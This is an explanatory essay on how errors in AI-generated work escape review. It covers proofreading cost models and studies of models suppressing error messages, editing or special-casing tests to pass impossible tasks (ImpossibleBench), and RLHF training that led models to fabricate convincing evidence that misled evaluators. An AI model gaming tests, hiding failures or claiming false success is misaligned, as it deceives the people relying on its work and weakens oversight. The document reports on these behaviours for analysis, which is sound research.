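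To estimate the finding rate during the search, Tatsuno and Kisi had the searcher scatter dummies that give the same signal as the real object and count how many she detected. In one example, the searcher wanted a 99.9% chance of finding the object if it was there. One rule that used dummies cut the average search from 13.3 units of time to 4.3. When an 87% chance was enough, the rule cut the average only from 1.22 to 1.16. Planting errors in a document lets a checker estimate the finding rate in the same way, provided that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

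Errors also differ in how easy they are to find. In *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, Tierney (1983) raised this objection to a 1982 model by Yang, Wackerly and Rosalsky that gave every misprint the same chance of detection. Most readers notice "adn" far more easily than two swapped letters in a long German journal title, and misprints like these are mostly easier to notice than a wrong equation number. Readers find the easy errors first, so the errors left after each reading are harder to find than average. A model with one average detection rate therefore underestimates how many remain.

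For example, suppose half the errors in the report model have a finding rate of 0.09 and half have 0.01. The average is 0.05, so the simple model predicts that 20% of errors will survive a 32-minute review. But 39% survive, leaving a residual risk of $39.

In Tierney's most extreme example, each reading catches 90% of misprints on average, and after four readings the true number remaining is 22 times the estimate. Tierney gives the standard deviation of the detection rate as 0.05, but the distribution that produces the factor of 22 has a standard deviation of about 0.10. With 0.05, the factor would be about 3. Even at 22 times the estimate, only about two of 1,000 misprints would remain, instead of 0.1. Tierney's advice to sort errors into kinds that are about equally hard to find, and to count each kind separately, still seems right.

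The exponential curve is an assumption. It suits a reader who moves around a text and notices errors more or less at random, but someone who compares a table with a ledger line by line may learn as much from the last line as from the first. If every line is equally likely to be wrong, each lookup is worth the same, so she should check either every line or none.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this choice on one language model that reviewed drafts by other models. The prompt specified that each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted 10 hours. Nine lookups covered every line, so a full check took 27 minutes and saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. In nearly every review, the model checked everything or nothing, and it switched from nothing to everything at an error rate close to 4.5%. Average effort across reviews rose with the logarithm of the error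 rate, as in the formula for t*, although no single review followed that pattern.

However, a partial check was better than a full check or none. When the experimenters fixed the number of lookups, one lookup caught 32% of the errors, three caught 48%, and nine caught all of them. At those rates, if 5% of drafts are wrong, the expected time lost is about 23 minutes with one lookup, 27 with a full check, and 30 with no check. The percentages are rough because each comes from only 25 faulty drafts, and the result is not direct evidence about human reviewers.

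### Reviews that introduce errors

Reviewers also raise false alarms and "correct" things that were right. The model does not account for this harm, which means that reviewers can't be compared on errors caught alone. *Who Should Verify?* (2026) compared two language models as reviewers of answers that a third had drafted. Haiku-4-5 corrected slightly more errors than GPT-5.4-mini (98 versus 93), but it also changed more correct answers into wrong ones (122 versus 66). As a result, Haiku-4-5's review lowered the number of correct answers from 786 to 762, while GPT-5.4-mini's raised it to 813.

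A rule in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) takes account of this. Review is worthwhile only if the chance that an item is already correct is below

1 − r − C/L

where r is the chance that the item is wrong after review, and C is the cost of the whole review. For a report with λ = 0.05, r is 1% and C/L is 1.6%, so the threshold is about 97.4%. The report has a 95% chance of being correct, and the reviewer should check it. But if she also turned more than about 2.5% of correct reports into wrong ones, r would be high enough to make the 32-minute review a waste of money.

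The price of a minute of review, c, may also need adjusting. *Queue & AI* (2026) applies the exponential formula to AI drafts that wait in a queue for a human reviewer. A minute spent on one draft delays all the drafts behind it, so c should include the cost of that delay. If including it raised c from $1 to $2 in the example, the best review time at λ = 0.05 would fall from 32 minutes to 18, and the residual risk would double to $40.

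### Errors that no amount of reading reveals

Some errors, such as a visa requirement missing from an itinerary, can stay invisible to a reviewer however long she looks at the page.

Let u be the share of errors that are invisible to her. They contribute upL to the residual risk, whatever she does. The best residual risk is now

c/λ + upL

With λ = 0.05 and u = 20%, this comes to $40, twice as much as before. The best review also shortens from 32 minutes to 28, because she has fewer errors to find. *Queue & AI* makes the same adjustment. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* has a version from search theory, with an "unsearchable" location that may contain the object and a penalty for giving up without finding it.

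Failed corrections also limit how far checking can reduce risk. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker who detects an error redoes the task, and the new attempt may also fail. If one new attempt in five fails, the effect on expected cost is the same as if one error in five had been invisible.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated such a floor with government data. SNAP is the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, a state whose payment errors total 6% or more of the benefits it issues will have to pay part of the cost of those benefits. Many states could lower their error rate by having experienced staff check cases before any money goes out. The simulation compared several ways of choosing what they check.

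In one version, an AI system would compare the documents in each file and flag discrepancies. It could flag a wage that a caseworker had copied wrongly from a payslip, but not income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file would point to it. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the system flags 80% of the errors it could in principle detect, that 80% of its flags are real, and that a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, real or false, and corrects 80% of the real errors. On these assumptions, staff spend about eight minutes for each error they correct, which is very little, because the flag shows them where to look.

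Even so, of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the 6% threshold, flags alone brought only 19 below it. Perfect detection of the detectable errors raised the number to 21. Halving the time per flag lowered the cost but brought no more jurisdictions under 6%. The range of error types that the system could detect made much more difference. Flags were enough in 14 jurisdictions when the range was narrower and in all 27 when it included unreported income. In Massachusetts, reviewers ran out of detectable errors while the state was still liable for hundreds of millions of dollars.

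When reviewers also searched unflagged cases, starting with those that a statistical model rated as riskiest, this lowered the leftover risk to below 6% in 26 of the 27 jurisdictions. Using the risk model without any flags achieved this in 25, but at the median it took about seven times as much checking effort as using both.

None of this involved an AI system. Chohlas-Wood used each error's recorded cause to decide whether a system could detect it, so the figure of 19 depends on an assumption, although a reasonable one. The figure of 26 needs more caution because the simulation gives an ordinary ten-minute check a 50% chance of correcting every error in the part of the case it covers, including errors that leave no trace in the file. A reviewer who only rereads the file would find few of those. The government auditors whose data Chohlas-Wood used found such errors by interviewing the households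 again and collecting new information, which takes much longer than ten minutes.

### Knowing which parts to check

So far the reviewer has treated every report alike. She can lower the total cost if she can tell which reports are more likely to be wrong. Suppose the 5% error rate is an average of two groups of equal size, one with a 9% error rate and one with 1%. At λ = 0.05, she should spend 44 minutes on each report in the first group and none on the second. Her average review time falls from 32 minutes to 22, and the total cost per report falls from $52 to $42.

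In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much a language model's stated confidence in each answer might reduce the review needed. The study covered six kinds of document work from financial services, such as extracting the terms of a fund, reconciling a balance with a list of transactions, and comparing fees across filings. Ahuja ran four models on each task in three set-ups, for a total of 72 configurations and 5,093 scored elements. In the first set-up, the model only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite its source, state its confidence, and decline to answer where the document gave no support. The third added a pass in which the model checked its own output against the source.

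Ahuja then asked how much of the output a person would have to inspect, starting with the lowest-confidence elements, to leave errors in at most 1% of elements. Ahuja set the confidence threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Share of output to review | Configurations that stayed within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Citations and stated confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 |
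| The same, plus self-checking | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 |

The plain set-up was slightly more accurate than the others, though the difference could easily be due to chance. It still needed twice as much review, because without a confidence signal the reviewer has no basis for choosing which elements to skip. Self-checking took 2.3 times as long as the plain set-up and saved little further review. According to the abstract, it was the only set-up that failed to hold the 1% limit, but citations and stated confidence also failed, in three configurations out of 20.

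The confidence signal was weak. The second set-up averaged 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 means confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 means it perfectly separates right from wrong. That was below Ahuja's minimum of 0.70 for real use. For summaries of long documents, the average was 0.52. A firm that used the 49% figure to plan its staffing for summaries would probably leave about half of them unchecked, including ones that needed checking.

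No human reviewers took part either. Nearly 4% of the plain set-up's elements were wrong, so it could stay within 1% only if people caught most of the errors they inspected, and the calculation appears to assume that they catch all of them. If they caught only 80%, a configuration from the second set-up that was just inside the limit could end up with about 1.8% of elements wrong. Using a single limit for every element also ignores differences in how serious errors are. In one of Ahuja's tasks, which screens names against a reference list, a missed match is a regulatory incident, while a false match only wastes some staff time.

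Ahuja, an independent researcher working alone, set the acceptance standards from practical experience. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which are cleaner than real ones, so reviewing probably takes more work in an actual office. Ahuja used synthetic documents because the program that wrote them also recorded the right answers, so no one had to compile the answer key by hand and risk misreading a document.

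Even so, one answer key wrongly classified a client as meeting certain size thresholds when the client's figures fell below all of them. Two models lost marks for correct answers, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. The study's automated checks all passed, and Ahuja found the error only after noticing an implausible result.

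## Why the errors that survive checks and training are mostly silent

A check can remove only the errors it reveals, so the ones it misses make up a larger share of those that remain. Compilers and tests have this effect on a program before anyone reads it. Training has a similar effect on the model that writes the program, because it makes low-scoring kinds of output rarer, and an error that nobody notices doesn't lower the score.

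### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose 100 scripts from a language model contain 25 errors, 20 loud and 5 silent. The furniture chain puts every script through a filter, which runs it and sends any error message back to the model for repair. This fixes 95% of the loud errors and none of the silent ones, leaving one loud error and five silent ones. The total falls from 25 to 6, while the silent share rises from 20% to 83%.

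The filter lets through one in 20 loud errors and every silent one, so the ratio of silent to loud errors rises 20-fold, here from 1:4 to 5:1. The silent errors are no worse than before, and the firm has 19 fewer errors to deal with. But it has lost some information about where the silent errors are. If three of the five were in scripts that also crashed, a programmer who read only the crashing scripts had a chance of finding those three. After the filter, nearly all of these scripts run without crashing, so they look like the rest.

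Some repairs also stop the error message without correcting what caused it. If 4 of the 19 repairs do this, 4 loud errors have become silent.

| | Loud errors | Silent errors | Total | Silent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 20 | 5 | 25 | 20% |
| After it, if all 19 repairs are genuine | 1 | 5 | 6 | 83% |
| After it, if 4 of the 19 only suppress the signal | 1 | 9 | 10 | 90% |

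A manager who counts error messages would see the same 95% improvement in both cases.

The filter may still reduce total risk, even though some repairs only suppress the signal. Suppose a loud error takes up an hour of a programmer's time and does no other harm. The filter saves 19 hours and adds four silent errors, so it leaves the firm worse off only if a silent error does more harm than losing 4.75 hours of that time. In general, the filter breaks even when the share of repairs that only suppress the signal equals the harm from a loud error divided by the harm from a silent one. A wrong discount that runs for weeks probably does far more harm than losing 4.75 hours. But if each crash takes the website down for an afternoon and most silent errors are trivial, the firm should keep the filter.

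### Repairs that only remove the error message

Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that builds risk models for lenders, described a small test of this in IEEE Spectrum in January 2026. A Python script was meant to add 1 to a column called "index_value", but the table had no such column, so Python stopped with an error naming the missing column. Twiss sent the error message to nine versions of ChatGPT and asked each one ten times for corrected code without commentary. No change to the code could have fixed the problem, because the data was missing.

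In nine of its ten replies, GPT-4 either explained that the column was probably missing or added code that would report the problem. GPT-4.1 printed the table's column names in nine of ten, so the programmer could look for the right one. GPT-5 used the row number in place of the missing column all ten times. Its code runs without an error but fills the new column with numbers unrelated to the missing data. Twiss reports the same trend in Anthropic's Claude models.

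The test used only one task, with ten trials per model, and its request for code without commentary discouraged the most useful reply. The column name may also have misled GPT-5, because Python programmers call a table's row labels its index, and some people who wrote that line would have wanted the row number. Twiss suggests that companies train models on whether users accept the code, which would favour code that runs, but admits this is a guess.

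*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a catalogue of coding-agent failures, includes a similar case. An agent dealt with a type-mismatch error by silently commenting out code, which left the code in the file but stopped it from running.

In a larger test, *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took programming tasks with unit tests (short automatic tests of one part of a program) and altered the tests to contradict the written description. In one task, the description implies that a function should return 2, but the altered test requires 3. The main instructions told the models to follow the description, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Zhong and colleagues counted passing the altered tests as cheating, because a program could pass only by violating the description.

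Zhong and colleagues altered one expected value in each task's tests, so that a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of these impossible tasks when they were drawn from real software projects, but only 2.9% when they were drawn from short, self-contained puzzles. When the project tests contradicted each other, it passed 54%. Some models edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote a special case for the exact input in the test, or redefined "equal" so that every comparison succeeded. A programmer who looks at the list of changed files can spot an edited test fairly easily, but a special case inside the program is harder to notice. Language models used to monitor the attempts caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on project tasks.

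The models could submit up to ten times and received a report of failed tests after each attempt, much like the scripts in the filter. On average across the models, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on the original project tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%. So the same feedback led to more repairs that appeared genuine and more cases where a model suppressed the sign of an error.

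These tasks had no honest solution, so the cheating rates don't show how often a model suppresses the signal when a genuine repair is available. The real figure corresponding to the "4 in 19" above is presumably much lower for most work, but neither Twiss nor Zhong and colleagues measured it.

Signals can also disappear in code that only passes them on. In the personal-assistant agent that Wu studied, a function summarised the results of automatic checks by counting those with the status "fail". A check that crashed had the status "error", so the function left it out, and the audit reported that every condition held even though many of the checks had crashed. Someone discovered the 67 empty checks in the same system only after deliberately breaking a condition to confirm that a new check would fail, and seeing it pass.

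### Repairs that pass the tests and leave the fault

A repair can also pass genuine tests because they don't cover the fault. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for such repairs in security work. They gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, which are programs that organise calls to a language model. Some of the frameworks assign the model roles such as planner, engineer and reviewer. Each task was to make insecure code secure or to fix a known vulnerability from an open-source project. All seven used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

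Of 1,030 valid runs, 252 produced code that passed the syntax and functional checks but raised a warning in one of two later screenings. One screening used Bandit, a program that searches Python code for known kinds of security weakness, and the other used a risk score that Bai and colleagues designed. They read the flagged code and confirmed 170 silent failures, including 39 in which the agent had built a relevant but incomplete defence. A second reviewer independently classified 35 of the flagged cases and rejected 3 of the 27 that the main reviewer had accepted.

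In one task, the original code built a command from a user's input and passed it to the operating system, so a malicious user could add other commands. The agent renamed some variables and limited the length of the input but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs. Nearly half of the confirmed failures (82) were omissions like this one. In another 52, the repair added a weakness that the original code didn't have, such as a password written into the program. In the remaining 36, the agent added a defence that an attacker could get around, and these had the highest average risk score (17.7, against 10.7 for omissions). A partial defence may also mislead a human reviewer into thinking the problem is fixed.

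The 170 failures come to about one run in six, but that rate doesn't show how common such failures are, because Bai and colleagues chose their later tasks to follow up patterns from the earlier ones. The count also leaves out any weakness that neither screening recognised, so their own method can also miss errors. "Silent" here means that functional tests don't reveal the fault. A firm that ran Bandit on every change would get a warning about many of these faults.

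The frameworks with a reviewer role did not do obviously better. In one case, the plan did not restrict file access to a safe folder, the engineer followed it, and the reviewer approved the program after checking that it worked. Bai and colleagues report that reviewers rarely flagged the weakness in the confirmed cases. But a case could be confirmed only if the weakness reached the final output, so the study can't show how many weaknesses the reviewers stopped.

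On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks left the same kind of weakness, and these tasks account for 107 of the 170 failures. A second agent is a poor check on the first if both tend to miss the same things. The shared model is one likely reason for the overlap, but the frameworks also worked from the same task descriptions, and Bai and colleagues did not vary the model to separate these explanations.

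### Wrong answers in place of no answer

Training changes how a model tends to respond, so its effects are harder to trace than those of a filter on finished code. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models that OpenAI, Meta and the BigScience project released between 2020 and 2023. Some were raw models, trained only to continue text, and others had been trained further to follow instructions, often with human feedback. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science, and practical tasks such as rearranging a timetable.

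Zhou and colleagues sorted each response as correct, avoidant or incorrect. An avoidant response doesn't answer the question, and it is usually easy to recognise. If a model replies that it can't add two 100-digit numbers, the user knows to use a calculator, but if it gives a wrong total, she has to redo the sum to discover the error.

Larger models with more training gave more correct answers. They also avoided fewer questions, often giving incorrect answers instead. In OpenAI's series, avoidance fell sharply from the smallest GPT-3 model to text-davinci-003, rose a little with GPT-3.5-turbo, and almost disappeared with GPT-4. The models got more hard questions wrong than easy ones, but they didn't avoid hard questions much more often.

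The decline is less simple than the paper's title suggests. Much of the raw models' avoidance was text that nobody could read as an answer, which is hardly prudence, although users could at least see that the model had failed. The same change can also look good or bad depending on the measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that an early model answers 20 questions in 100 correctly, avoids 60 and gets 20 wrong, and a later one answers 60 correctly, avoids 2 and gets 38 wrong. Wrong answers have risen from 25% of the failures to 95%, but they have fallen from 50% of the answers given to 39%. Someone who believes every answer is therefore misled less often per answer, but 38 times in total instead of 20.

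Zhou and colleagues also asked people to judge whether model outputs were correct. Participants often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they could recognise as difficult. They accepted few enough wrong answers to suggest a safe range only for easy additions and a somewhat wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to verify. Most participants were not experts, and a specialist might have rejected more of the wrong science answers.

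The paper suggests that developers' aims explain the trend. Benchmarks reward correct answers, and human feedback has usually penalised answers that hedge or look uncertain. A model can score better by guessing than by answering "I don't know" if some guesses are right and the people giving feedback miss some of the wrong ones. The study compared finished models, so it could not test this explanation directly.

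### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the training themselves in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (training on human feedback) usually scores outputs with a second model, the reward model, which developers train to predict people's judgements. A high score doesn't guarantee a correct output, because people make mistakes and the reward model inherits them.

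The experiment used two models with about 7 billion parameters each, which was small even in 2024. Llama 2 answered questions about long stories or articles by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it twice, once with a reward model built for this task and once with a general one based on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two models. DeepSeek-Coder wrote programs for coding problems. There was too little human data to train a reward model for this task, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest of the problem's tests. This was similar to how the evaluators checked programs in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

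Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

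| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after RLHF | Judgements that were mistaken, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for the task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The rates in the middle column cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the number of wrong answers can't explain the increase. The models' accuracy barely improved in any setting, yet evaluators approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of the output. The evaluators' mistake rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing between two answers.

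The evaluators had not become careless after RLHF. They still used the full three minutes on the questions, and on the programs they spent slightly longer than before (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes with the trained model, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

The evaluators' written reasons help explain what changed. Before RLHF, the question-answering model often invented evidence that was irrelevant or made no sense, and it sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. After RLHF, it still invented evidence, but the evidence was more convincing. For a question about open-access publishing, it made up quotations with named researchers and precise sums of money, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. It also picked real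 fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, and it kept its argument consistent. When its reasoning failed, the error was often in a subtle step about cause and effect.

RLHF changed the wrong programs in a way that closely resembles the filter's effect. Before RLHF, they typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterward, many passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. For one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first. The evaluators also liked to look for lines that might read past the end of a list, a mistake that makes a program crash, and the trained model wrote fewer of those lines. Its wrong programs were more tangled and had fewer separate functions, so evaluators found them harder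 to follow and relied more on their tests.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained the same starting models with a reward for actual correctness, which for programs meant passing every official test. Accuracy rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong output rose much less than under the original reward. This suggests that the harm came from what the original reward failed to measure, although evaluators judged only 160 of the 250 problems in this version. They also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on their own model.

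### A reward model that never saw the story

The most serious criticism is that neither reward model for the questions received the story during training, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found by reading the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. Each model scored an argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself. A false claim about the story could therefore lower the score only if it sounded wrong to someone who had never seen the story.

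Even the model that answered the questions saw only the start of each story. The stories average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the training code cut them off after 482. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to settle the question. In their rerun of the experiment, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. With so much of the story missing, the model could rarely learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to argue well for the answer it chose.

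They then fixed the set-up for the general reward model by giving both models the full story, replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and asking for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had slipped from about 52% to 50%. When they brought back the shortened stories while keeping the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original decline therefore depended partly on the older model or the prompt style.

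*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. The team says that shortened inputs are common in training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because real people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer. Chandna and colleagues object that Wen's paper never mentions this. They are nearly right, since an appendix table lists the inputs to each stage of training without the passage, but the text doesn't point out the omission or discuss its consequences.

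The reply is a reasonable defense of hiding the story from the reward model. Wen's evaluators had access to the passage but could not have read it all in three minutes. At 250 words a minute, they could have read about a fifth of a 5,000-token story. A reward model with no access to the story is an extreme case of the same limitation. But the reply doesn't justify hiding the story from the model that had to answer, since a company that wanted correct answers would be unlikely to do that on purpose.

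There is less reason to doubt the programming result. The code truncated roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that evaluators found hard to read. Even so, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws accounted for most of the effect. They didn't rerun any of the human evaluations, the programming experiment, or the experiment with the task-specific reward model.

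People did accept more errors from these particular models, and the critique doesn't change that. It does undermine the claim that ordinary RLHF produces an increase of this size. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on users' reactions. The flawed experiment also illustrates how the filter works. When the reward can't reflect whether a claim fits the story, training removes arguments that sound weak but leaves false ones that sound strong.

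### Abstention and false success in newer models

The models in both training studies are now old, and developers have since had time to train models to abstain (decline requests they can't fulfil). In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested whether models abstain on coding requests. They wrote 270 requests that nobody could satisfy, such as one for a package that doesn't exist or an algorithm proved impossible, and gave them to 17 openly downloadable models along with 91 similar requests that had solutions.

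The models produced ungrounded code for 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. Most of the rest were acceptable answers, such as code that corrected a misspelt package name. The best model went wrong on 23% of these requests and the worst on 90%. Only one of the 1,547 responses to the solvable requests was a wrongful refusal, so the models could probably have refused much more often before users noticed any loss.

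About two-thirds of the ungrounded responses gave no hint of a problem. When asked how to use an invented package called "@secure-io/sanitize" to clean up text from users, the model with the best overall record replied that the package came from Microsoft and described its options. The false attribution gives a programmer a reason not to look the name up. Stronger models more often warned that something might not exist, but then wrote the code anyway. Dasu and colleagues counted this as a failure, though the warning can still help a reader decide what to check.

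Models failed more often when a request looked ordinary. They caught 86% of misspelt package names but wrote code for 94% of correctly spelt fictional ones. Presenting a task as routine work instead of as a question raised the failure rate by 21 percentage points.

The failure rate for impossible algorithms and contradictory requirements fell from 84% among the smallest models to 32% among the largest, but for invented packages and features it fell only from 88% to 61%. If the surviving errors were always the silent ones, the rate should have fallen more for invented packages and features, because an invented package normally causes an error on installation (unless an attacker has registered the name), while a program that claims to do the impossible may well compile and run. Larger models probably improved less on invented packages because a model can work out from the request that an algorithm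 is impossible but can't deduce which names are in a registry. Still, 43% of all the ungrounded responses contained code that would compile and run and was wrong only in what its comments or explanation claimed.

Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged the responses. Its judgments matched human labels in 130 of 138 test cases, so judging errors are unlikely to explain differences this large. The study did not include the leading commercial models.

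A related problem is false success, in which a model presents an unfinished task as done. Passing an impossible test is one form of it, and Zhong and colleagues found that how often models did this depended heavily on the instructions. On the contradictory puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under one of the looser prompts and 1% of the time under the strictest, which told it to stop and report a faulty test. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from more than 85% to 33%. The difference was smaller on the project tasks, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%.

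They also let the models give up by submitting a phrase that ended the run and flagged the task for a person. On the contradictory project tasks, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it slightly lowered performance on solvable tasks. Giving up in this way turns a silent error into something close to a loud one. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so a firm would have to test it on the model it uses.

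These results don't establish a general trend since Zhou's study. In the project tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7, but OpenAI's models improved less, and GPT-5, the strongest performer tested, was among those that cheated most. Twiss's comparison suggests more suppression in newer models, but on much thinner evidence. Dasu and colleagues compared models by size instead of release date, and none of the three studies repeated Zhou's questions. GPT-5's drop from 54% to 9% also shows that the rate of false success depends on the instructions as well as the model, so comparing two models under different prompts can't show that one generation is more honest than another.

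## Why fluent and confident text hides mistakes from readers

Few readers can look up every claim in a document, so they judge it partly by its *fluency*, or how easily it reads. But a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one, and language models write fluent sentences nearly all the time. This hides errors in three ways: polish is no longer a sign of careful work, text that reads easily feels true, and confident or long answers make readers surer than they should be.

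### When polish stops being evidence

Suppose a manager receives 100 drafts from her staff, and 20 contain a serious error. People in a hurry may neglect both their spelling and their figures, so suppose also that 60% of the drafts with an error are sloppy, with typos or half-finished sentences, compared with 10% of the rest. That makes 12 sloppy drafts with an error and 8 without. If the manager checks only these 20, she checks 12 of the 20 drafts that contain an error, or 60%.

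An AI then takes over the writing. Again 20 drafts in 100 are wrong, but now only 2% of both the correct and the wrong drafts are sloppy, so sloppiness no longer helps her choose which drafts to check. To find 60% of the errors, she has to check 60% of the drafts. The times in the table assume that a check takes ten minutes and always finds the error.

| | Staff drafts | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
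| Drafts with an error | 20 in 100 | 20 in 100 |
| Chance that a sloppy draft is wrong | 60% | 20% |
| Chance that a tidy draft is wrong | 10% | 20% |
| Drafts to check to reach 60% of the errors | 20 | 60 |
| Checking time per error found | 17 min | 50 min |

The AI makes no more errors than the staff did, but the manager has to check more drafts to catch as many because she has lost a quick way of deciding where to look. A more accurate model could make up for this. If only 10 AI drafts in 100 were wrong, checking any 20 of the 100 would find about 2 errors and miss about 8, the same number she missed in the staff's drafts. So the AI would have to make half as many errors as the staff did for her to miss no more than before with the same amount of checking.

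Past experience makes the problem worse. The manager has learned that a tidy draft has a 10% chance of being wrong, but for an AI draft the chance is 20%. In the earlier cost model, with a finding rate of 0.05 per minute, a loss of $2,000 and time at $1 a minute, she should check the AI draft for 60 minutes. If she relies on the 10% figure, she stops after 46 and leaves an expected loss of $40 instead of $20.

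The rates above are invented, but AI text does contain very few spelling or grammar mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowd workers marked errors in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by four models, all of them now old. They marked spelling or grammar mistakes in 0.8% to 1.4% of outputs, depending on the model, and factual errors in 4% to 7%. The study doesn't show whether outputs with language mistakes were also more likely to contain factual errors.

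Fluent wording can also mislead a reader about a single sentence. Suppose a German supplier writes "Wir können nicht vor dem 3. März liefern", meaning that it can't deliver before 3 March. The garbled translation "We can not before the 3 March deliver" keeps that meaning, while the fluent "We can deliver by 3 March" is wrong. A buyer who doesn't read German and has learned to distrust garbled translations will trust the wrong sentence more than the right one. A bilingual colleague with the original email would notice the mistake in seconds.

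### Wrong words that fit the sentence

People usually answer "two" when asked how many of each animal Moses took on the ark, even if they know that Noah built it. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Büttner's doctoral thesis, *Moses and the Ark* (2002), tabulates two decades of experiments on it. In the first, published by Erickson and Mattson in 1981, people saw each question on a screen for five seconds and failed to notice the wrong name 52% of the time. That experiment used only four such questions, and most later experiments found lower rates.

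A wrong word has to be related to the right one for people to miss it. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God, and both their stories involve water. If "Nixon" replaces "Moses", the illusion disappears. In a Dutch experiment in Büttner's table, people missed 29% of wrong words that were closely related to the right one and 16% of those that were less related.

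The rest of the sentence also affects whether readers notice an error. Barton and Sanford asked people where to bury the survivors of an accident. Depending on the wording, 73% to 93% noticed that survivors shouldn't be buried when the accident was a bicycle crash, but 26% to 46% did when it was a plane crash. This is presumably because people expect burials after a plane crash. When the question was about burying "the surviving dead", 23% objected.

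Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, describe the best-supported explanation for why readers miss mistakes. A reader first roughly compares the sentence with what she knows, and she inspects the wording closely only if the two don't match well. A language model continues a text with words that suit what came before, so when it gets a name or a date wrong, the wrong one will often pass the rough comparison.

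Trying harder to catch errors helps less than one might hope. In Reder and Kusbit's experiments, which are also in Büttner's table, people were told to watch for wrong terms and still missed 24% to 35% of them. Studying the correct facts beforehand made them faster and more accurate overall, but in two of the experiments it only lowered the share of wrong terms they missed from 35% to 31%. They weren't skimming, since they read the wrong words they missed more slowly than the other content words in the sentence.

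People noticed wrong words more often when the sentence emphasized them. In a French experiment, they missed 9% of wrong words placed after "It was", as in "It was Moses who took two of each animal", and 34% when the emphasis fell on another word. People also did better with only one task. Those who only looked for wrong terms responded correctly to 62% of the faulty questions, compared with 40% for those who also had to answer the questions. Büttner notes that some of this gain probably reflects a greater willingness to call any question faulty. Still, someone who reads a report to use it, and hopes to notice errors along the way, has two tasks, like the group that scored 40%.

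### Ease of reading and the dispute over hard type

The Moses illusion depends mainly on meaning, but people may also take the physical ease of reading as a sign of truth. Psychologists call this ease *processing fluency*. Song and Schwarz cite an experiment by Reber and Schwarz in which people were more likely to accept statements such as "Osorno is a city in Chile" when the colour of the print made them easy to read. In another experiment, people found "woes unite foes" more believable than "woes unite enemies", which means the same but doesn't rhyme. The proposed explanation is that familiar things are easy to take in, so people treat ease as a sign that they have come across a claim before and that other people probably believe it.

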